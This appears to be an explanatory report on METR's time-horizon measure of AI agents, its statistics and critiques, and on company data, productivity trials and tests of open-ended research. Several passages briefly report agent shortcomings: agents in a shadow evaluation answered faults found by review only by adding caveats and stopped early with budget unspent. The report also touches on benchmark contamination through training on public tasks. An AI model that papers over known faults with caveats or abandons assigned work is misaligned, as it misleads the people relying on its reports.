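A usable-work rate describes one agent on one company's tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with results from elsewhere. The time horizon is an attempt at a common unit. It expresses ability as a length of task, measured by the time a person would need to do it. METR introduced it in March 2025, and Lee calls METR's chart of horizons the most famous in AI.

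### From test runs to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, set out the method:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The first suite had 170. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four files. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a trading program run 30 times faster takes eight hours.
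2. Time skilled people on them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). If no timed attempt has succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.
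3. Run the agent several times on every task and grade each run as a pass or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. Read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve in step 4 is

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for the task and σ is the logistic function, which also appears in Epoch AI's capability index. A program chooses h and β separately for each model. If a task's length equals h, the logarithms cancel and the predicted chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal (h/t)^β, so each doubling of the length divides the odds by 2^β. The horizon at any other success rate p is

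h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

which for 80% is h(1/4)^(1/β).

The program finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Some tasks are closely related, such as crosswords of several sizes, so METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Sixteen crosswords then count as much as four unrelated tasks. The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap that draws families at random, then tasks within them, then runs of those tasks.

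### Claude Opus 4.5 as a worked example

METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers are enough to recover the slope. The ratio 27/289 is 0.093, and it has to equal (1/4)^(1/β). Taking logarithms gives

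β = ln(1/4) / ln(0.093) = 0.58

Each doubling of the task's length therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.5. The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and 22% of 40-hour tasks. These estimates come from a fit reconstructed from two published points, without the results on individual tasks. The 40-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

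The slope is shallow, so a small change in success rate shifts the horizon a lot, which helps explain why horizons are so imprecise. Suppose Opus 4.5 had passed 55% of five-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the same slope. Its 50% horizon would rise 41%, from 289 minutes to about 407.

### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

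P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% horizon is the half-life. The 80% horizon has to be 0.32 times as long, since 0.5^0.32 is about 0.8. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes METR published.

A third curve, the Weibull, allows the failure rate to change with task length. It replaces t/h with (t/h)^k, and k = 1 gives Ord's constant rate. Opus 4.5's two published points require a k of about 0.48, so each further hour of human work adds less risk of failure than the hour before.

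| Human time | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% | 72% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% | 15% |

A constant failure rate fits these figures badly. It fit METR's first results better, though 50% horizons there were about five times as long as 80% horizons, and a constant rate predicts 3.1 times.

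But the figure of 27 minutes may be too low. Until March 2026, METR's program included a term that penalised steep slopes. In a technical note that month, METR called this a mistake. The penalty generally lowered 80% horizons and, for strong models, raised 50% horizons, which widened the gap between them. Agents also occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so a few of them can flatten the whole fitted curve.

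METR demonstrated the second effect by changing every Claude Opus 4.6 run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success in its results. Although this record is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, compared with the 2.9 hours the half-life would predict. A constant failure rate plus a small chance of a blunder on any task might therefore describe agents fairly well. The results for Claude Mythos Preview also seem to fit this description, with horizons of roughly 16 hours at 50% and, according to Naam, 4 hours at 80%, where the half-life would predict about 5.

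For tasks of about an hour, the choice between the logistic and Weibull curves hardly matters. METR found that the two curves predict results on unseen families of tasks about equally well. They differ mainly on tasks longer than any in the suite, where there are no results to test them against.

### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up less. An agent that ran a simulated vending machine for ten hours did not show a ten-hour horizon by doing so. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, for the same reason that the hundred renames are not a long-horizon task.

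The horizon also covers only certain kinds of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January 2026 post for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors listed its limitations. The same method gave similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. The author estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On a set of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success. If human time doesn't predict success, the fitted slope is near zero and a horizon has no meaning.

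A subtler mistake is to overlook that METR times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. When METR had people fix issues in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

For the currency change, an engineer who knows the invoicing code would need two days, or about 16 hours, and Opus 4.5's curve gives a 33% chance of success at that length. But a newcomer might need five times as long. At 80 hours the curve gives 16%, though the suite has no tasks near that length to support the figure. A team that looks up its own engineers' estimates on METR's chart will therefore expect too much of the model.

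### The doubling time

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every step up is a doubling, and fits a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The later version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, kept that figure but added "software" to the title, which describes more accurately what METR measured.

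In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows how the doubling time changed.

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
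| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row of the newer column still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. The line since 2023 became steeper because the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

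The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon, though it depends on the choice of tasks. If every horizon were ten times too long, correcting them would lower the trend line without changing its slope, and at 131 days per doubling each milestone would arrive about 14 months later. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis in several ways to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. That analysis couldn't test whether METR's stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and the line too flat.

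Predictions from the line are much weaker. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and doubling every 131 days would give mid-2027. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth models to the same results and found that they fit equally well but gave very different forecasts.

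### Running out of hard tasks

A curve can locate the 50% point reliably only if the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of it. The tasks that a model fails set the upper limit, and by early 2026 few of those were left. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the original suite, but METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest.

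METR's larger suite narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6, released in February, then solved some of the hardest tasks, and Lee reports that METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Its estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier, but the interval was too wide to show how much of the jump was real.

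A few tasks can change a result this much. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five of its tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research jobs. Opus 4.5 had passed four of these five in 0 to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 passed the same four in 86 to 100%. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

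In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put the model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours. METR's page has since carried the notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The shortage of hard tasks also helps explain the very wide interval for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, since almost nothing in the data could rule out a very long horizon.

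METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, state their conclusion in the full title, which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models did worse on new tasks that call for judgment. (Newsroom America also credits the original plot with a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven, and four is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.)

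Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. For the original suite, METR used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Timing three people on a single month-long task of 160 hours would take 480 hours, nearly a fifth of that total. Longer suites will therefore probably rely even more on estimated times. Horizons from different versions of the suite shouldn't be plotted on one trend line unless METR has measured some of the same models with both versions.

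### How the analysis changes the answer

In a March 2026 note, METR tried other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. It focused on Opus 4.6, which was then the model closest to the limit of what the task suite could measure and so the most sensitive to these choices.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
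| Leave out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most | Lower for most recent models |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models | Little change |
| Correct for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models | Perhaps 20% higher |

METR is least sure of the last row, where it could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. The note estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. These errors don't simply cancel out. Some tasks appear to be among the longest only because one tester was slow or a researcher guessed too high, and a model that passes them gets credit for more difficulty than it faced.

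Leaving out failed human attempts causes an error in the opposite direction. METR excludes them because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But when someone gives up after five hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. Outside the suite of very short tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, so METR's times leave out nearly half of the attempts. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. This is about as large as the reduction METR expects from correcting the errors in human times, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

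The estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 changed while the model stayed the same. It was about 4.8 hours in late 2025, 5.3 hours on the new suite in January and 4.9 hours after METR removed the penalty in March. All three are well inside the interval for the first estimate, which ran from 1.8 to 20.4 hours. METR concludes in its note that reasonable choices generally keep estimates inside the intervals, and that the selection of tasks matters more than any of these choices.

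Two models' horizons can also differ by a large factor without a correspondingly large difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

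This doesn't make the recent speed-up an illusion, because the faster doublings came in the harder stretch. By Lee's figures, the best models' time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, doubling about every six months through the easy stretch. From there to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, in the harder stretch, a doubling took between three and four months. If the 12 hours are roughly right, Nguyen and Fithian's result makes the later progress look more impressive.

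### Unrealistic tasks and unusual testers

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, and that it's hard to name anything of substance that we can learn from it. His two main complaints are about the tasks and the people whose completion times define the tasks' lengths.

Witkin says the tasks are contrived. A program can score all of them, which leaves little room for judgment. None involves working with or against anyone else, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin took this list from METR's paper and credits METR for publishing it. Kwa and colleagues had tested how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier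 tasks of the same length, but their progress over time was similar on messy and clean tasks.

METR also found an exponential trend when it repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified and in other fields. Witkin replied in Transformer, which published his article, that these tests have the same faults as METR's, since annotators guess many of the human times, the tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. He is right that several tests with the same bias can't confirm one another. METR's author concedes part of this in the January post. Companies can train a model on any task that a program can grade, so an evaluator who doesn't want to overstate real ability needs tasks more realistic than the companies' own.

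Witkin also calls the sample of testers very small and biased towards METR's own peers. The testers made hundreds of attempts, which is not a tiny number for this kind of work, but most tasks got only a few and many of the long ones got none. Most testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A more typical programmer might need longer, which would lengthen every horizon. A METR author notes that the best engineers at AI companies would be faster, which would shorten them. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

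An error of that size would ruin a comparison between two models from the same year if it affected them differently. It matters much less for the trend, because the task lengths in METR's suite span a factor of about 10,000. Witkin's criticism is therefore strongest against people who treat the trend as a forecast of job losses. It is weaker against the narrower claim that models have improved rapidly at self-contained software tasks, and it doesn't show that the results are meaningless.

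### The 50% standard

A 50% success rate is too low for work such as accounting. METR's author acknowledges that a 50% horizon doesn't show which jobs a company can hand over, and says that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

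METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest point to measure. A higher rate requires many more tasks that the model almost always passes, and a few accidental failures on those tasks can greatly change the result. By the author's estimate, a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

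The 80% horizon is a compromise, and METR publishes it alongside the 50% horizon. The two aren't independent measurements, because both come from the same h and β. If a new model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model has got no worse at any task. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, while its 50% horizon was the highest METR had recorded. The Decoder concluded that the model mainly excelled at longer tasks, but part of the pattern may come from using one curve to calculate both horizons.

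Anyone who needs a high success rate should therefore look at the results the curve was fitted to, such as the share of tasks under an hour that the model passed in every run. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with plots that show how well the curve fits, especially as suites add longer tasks.

### Estimating a horizon with a few tasks

A team can calculate a rough horizon from its own tests. With only 20 tasks, it shouldn't try to estimate the slope. METR's note found that one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each, so the team can borrow a value such as 0.58. If the tasks all take a person about t hours and the agent passes a share p of them, its 50% horizon is

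h = t(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the 20 tasks take 16 hours each and the agent completes six, or 30%. The horizon is then about 3.7 hours. But the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%, which corresponds to horizons from about 20 minutes to 16 hours. The range is this wide partly because the slope is shallow, so a modest change in the pass rate means a large change in the horizon.

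The team would rely less on the borrowed slope if it used tasks of several lengths, chosen so that the agent passes nearly all of the shortest and fails most of the longest. It should also record whose work was timed. If it timed its own engineers, the horizon will be much shorter than the one METR would report for the same model, because people who know the code finish the same work in less time.

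The conversion is useful if the team wants to follow several generations of models over the years, as its tasks will have to get longer. To decide whether an agent can take on a two-day job now, the team should use the 30%, which was measured directly on two-day jobs and doesn't depend on an assumed curve.

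## Checking test results against real work

The team's 30% comes from two-day jobs in its own code, but an engineer had already settled what each job required, confirmed that it was possible and written tests for the result. At work, new jobs usually arrive without this preparation.

### What a test leaves out of a job

Suppose the currency change came up today for the first time. The sales manager wants to convert old invoices at the current exchange rate and the accountant objects, so the agent would start without a clear goal. Nobody can write complete automatic checks until they agree. Even then, no program can judge whether the new invoice page will confuse customers. A colleague is editing the storage code that week. Everyone in the office knows that the largest customer gets its invoices through a separate script, but nobody has written this down.

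Benchmark designers remove most of these difficulties because they need reproducible results. The newsletter Understanding AI describes typical benchmark tasks as well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. METR's tasks also tend to need no additional context, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay that compares time horizons with real jobs.

Agents also have an advantage in real work because they can get help. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A benchmark run without help may therefore underestimate what an agent and a person can do together, while still overestimating what the agent would do alone with an unclear request.

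### OpenAI's data on its own researchers

OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives success rates for the tasks that its researchers actually give to coding agents. The headline figures follow.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI explained that the task lengths were estimates of how long a human would take, not measured times, and that an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. The analysis excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and the graph omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for the November report, which describes tasks that agents complete on their own, so the two reports' figures shouldn't be joined into one series.

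These choices could bias the results. A request such as "fix this crash" has a clear outcome, while "find out why the model got worse at French" may not, so leaving out uncertain cases probably favours tasks that resemble benchmark items. If the classifier mislabelled 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a true success rate of 87.5% would be measured as 80%.

The rates differ greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from the November report, as cited in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

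| Type of work | Agent success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

Some categories are broader than others and may overlap. Even so, someone who knew only that agents complete 46% of tasks of a certain length could badly misjudge the categories at either end of the table. The invoicing team should likewise keep separate completion rates for different kinds of work, such as answering questions about the code and changing the database.

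### Naam's argument

Naam, who writes about technology, used the company data to argue that forecasters greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. According to Naam, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. The chart covers a single period, so it shows no trend. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

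Estimates that convert index scores into METR horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which implies roughly nine hours and six hours, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but says that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

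The two length bands in OpenAI's headline figures allow a rough check. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the bands, with their midpoints assumed to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's, although that is partly luck, since Naam had more data and adjusted it upwards. Our estimate is also extrapolated from tasks of more than two hours down to tasks of minutes. The 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is only a little slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon barely moved because the agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve.

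Naam's conclusion about slow growth therefore depends heavily on the choice of 80%. That choice is sensible for a manager who wants to leave agents unsupervised, but it is a weaker basis for saying that agents have hardly improved at real work.

### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap comes from the benchmark figures. The nine-hour and six-hour figures are conversions from an index, and METR hadn't measured 80% horizons that long. The longest measured one that Naam gives is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's 16 minutes is 15 times shorter than that, not 33 times. This understates the gap somewhat, because the models OpenAI's researchers used in October were probably stronger than Mythos Preview.

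Whose working time each side uses matters more. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster than the people METR times, which would reduce the gaps to 3.3 and 4.1 times. This correction is valid only if OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experts. If the classifier estimated how long a typical programmer would take, both sides' times already refer to similar people, and the gap stays as large as Naam says. OpenAI's September description, "the estimated time a human would take", fits either reading.

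Two other explanations account for less of the gap. *Where's my ten minute AGI* argues that requiring high reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold, but both sides of Naam's comparison already use 80% reliability. The essay also suggests that METR's pay scheme encouraged testers to guess quickly or give up early. Quick guesses that happened to be right would make METR's tasks look shorter than they are, so correcting for them would widen the gap.

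Vague instructions affect the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Good benchmarks include only tasks that someone has confirmed are possible, but a researcher may ask for something no one could do. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the agents' success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the same fitted curve would put the 80% horizon at 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. Naam has already allowed for this in the 16 minutes, so it can't also explain the remaining gap.

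The hardest problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. They probably keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the agent's success rate. As models improve, researchers may delegate harder tasks, and the success rate would then understate the improvement. Delegating more of the easy types would have the opposite effect. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation could explain part of its gain.

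There is some evidence that delegation shifted towards easier types of task. In OpenAI's September analysis, writing research and infrastructure code dominated agent use in January, and technical help and run monitoring had grown notably by August. The two that grew now have the highest success rates in the table. If 30% of an agent's tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, its average success rate at the October rates would be 41%. If monitoring rose to half of the tasks, the average would be 52%, even if the model had not improved.

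Only a very large shift of this kind could explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%, so the agents almost certainly got better too. But we can't tell from OpenAI's data how much they improved, and Naam's calculation has the same problem.

The most defensible conclusion is that a time horizon converted from benchmark scores can be several times too long for a company's own work, and possibly dozens of times too long. The size of the error depends mostly on whose time the company estimated.

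### Why a 46% success rate can still be useful

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, even though an 80% horizon of 16 minutes sounds almost useless. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents per day at list prices. Infobae describes an internal survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

An agent that often fails can still save time if it's easy to describe the task and check the result. Suppose a person would need H hours for a task, the agent produces usable work in a share s of attempts, and the person spends d hours describing the task and r hours checking the result. If a failed attempt leaves nothing useful and the person then does the task by hand, delegating saves time when

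sH > d + r

For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, an attempt saves time on average if describing the task and checking the result take less than 83 minutes in total (0.46 × 3 hours). At a 25% success rate, the limit is 45 minutes. A large change that needs two hours of review would exceed both limits. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every failure.

Only timing people can show whether AI saves them time in practice. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools from early 2025. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

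The models in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% is weak evidence about agents in December 2026. The mistaken self-reports are more relevant, because they are a reason to treat the preference of 27 of 28 researchers as stronger evidence that people like working with agents than of how much time agents save.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. But 30 to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the trial may well have underestimated the speed-up. It gets harder to find people willing to work without AI as the tools improve, and METR decided to change the design of its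 experiments.

The effect on a whole company is even harder to measure. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, according to Naam. METR thought AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the increase. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Without a similar company that didn't use AI for comparison, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

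### Tests of judgment

All these figures leave out work whose quality only a knowledgeable person can judge. METR tested such work in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently meet METR's minimum standard and still not be one its staff would use. The test has no answer key, and the judges all came from one organisation with firm views about good evaluations, so small differences between models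 would mean little. Matt Putz, who contributed to the report, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

METR had found a similar weakness earlier in the year. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) drew partly on eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

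*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August by AI as Normal Technology, describes a longer test that it calls a shadow evaluation. A group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. The group then gave agents the same questions, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

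The group spent over a hundred hours reading the records. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers. Both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of the budget for model use spent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

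This is useful evidence about how agents fail, but two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon automate research, so they invited collaborators who disagreed. The collaborators still couldn't agree on whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on early conclusions. A different harness might also have helped the agents, for example by restarting one that stopped early.

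The method is appealing because the answers were not online and the judges had spent months on the same question. Few other tests of open-ended work have either advantage.

### Problems with answers that a program can check

Agents have succeeded at some checkable problems that take far longer than any task in METR's suite. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* attributes the solution to an internal model. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof. If all the agents ran throughout, they did about 880,000 hours of work in total, or about a century.

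Two months later, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A shorter proof is easy to accept because the computer can check it just as it checked the long one.

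A reliable checker makes repeated attempts worthwhile even at a very low success rate. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99%, and the checker will identify it. Agents working on a proof also share partial results, which makes the real process more complicated, but the advantage is the same. A time horizon measured with one attempt per run can't show this advantage.

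Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The evidence that there is a gap is strong. An earlier example comes from eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*, which reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science questions in December 2025 and 25% on open-ended research tasks. (The research tasks may simply have been harder, so openness need not explain the whole difference.)

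It is much less certain that the gap between checkable and open-ended work is growing. To show that, researchers would have to measure both repeatedly on comparable scales. METR's verdicts on models' evaluation design became more favorable over the past year, so models are getting better at open-ended work too. The proofs of 2026 make it plausible that checkable work is improving faster, but there is no common unit for comparing a proof with a useful research idea.

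Success rates in OpenAI's table also depend on more than whether a program can check the result. Serving code is fairly easy to check, since engineers can measure its speed and compare its output with the old version's. Yet it has the lowest success rate in the table, while communication, which is harder to grade, reaches 69%. Agents may lack the context that serving code requires, or may fail because the software is complicated.

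A low success rate on single tasks also doesn't rule out a large benefit. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the total cost of serving its models by 20%, according to The Tribune. Engineers can try many changes to serving software and keep the ones that measurably help.

Programs can check part of the invoicing team's currency change. They can confirm that every old invoice still loads with its total unchanged, but they can't settle the argument between the sales manager and the accountant or show that customers understand the new page. Repeated attempts therefore help with the storage code, but each extra attempt at the page gives a person more to review.

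### A small trial in one's own workplace

The team can test an agent on its ordinary work without a research department. This plan uses 40 jobs and takes account of the problems above:

1. **Take the jobs as they come.** The team lists the next 40 jobs that would each take an engineer between one and eight hours, before anyone tries an agent on them. It keeps the original wording of each request, even if it's vague. If the team removes a job, it records the reason.
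2. **Estimate before starting.** The engineer who would do the job writes down the expected hours, the type of work and what would count as finished. The engineer should also note how much time AI is likely to save, so that the team can compare this guess with the result.
3. **Draw lots.** Half of the jobs go to engineers who may use the agent, and half to engineers who work without it. A job stays in its original group even if the engineer ignores the agent or secretly uses one. Moving jobs afterwards would bring back the choice that the draw removed.
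4. **Fix the conditions.** The model, harness, budget and access rights stay the same throughout. The agent works on a copy of the code and can't change customers' data.
5. **Count all the human time.** This includes describing the task, answering the agent's questions, reviewing, repairing and redoing failed work. The team also records whether the agent finished without help.
6. **Judge the results blind.** An engineer who did neither version of the job decides whether to accept it, without knowing which group it came from. A month later, the team counts the faults that have appeared since.
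7. **Report two results.** One is the share of the agent's jobs that were usable without help, by length and type. The other is the human time per accepted job in each group, with a confidence interval.

The interval will be wide. If actual times typically differ from the engineers' estimates by a factor of about 1.6, the 95% interval for the ratio of times with 20 jobs in each group reaches about a factor of 1.4 in either direction. A trial of that size could detect that the agent halves the time, but it would probably miss a 20% reduction. The team would need about 80 jobs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect.

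If engineers refuse to work without AI, as METR's developers did, the team can compare two agents instead. It would then learn which agent saves more time, but not whether either is better than working without AI. The team shouldn't let the engineers leave out jobs they would hate to do without it, because the agent probably matters most on those jobs.

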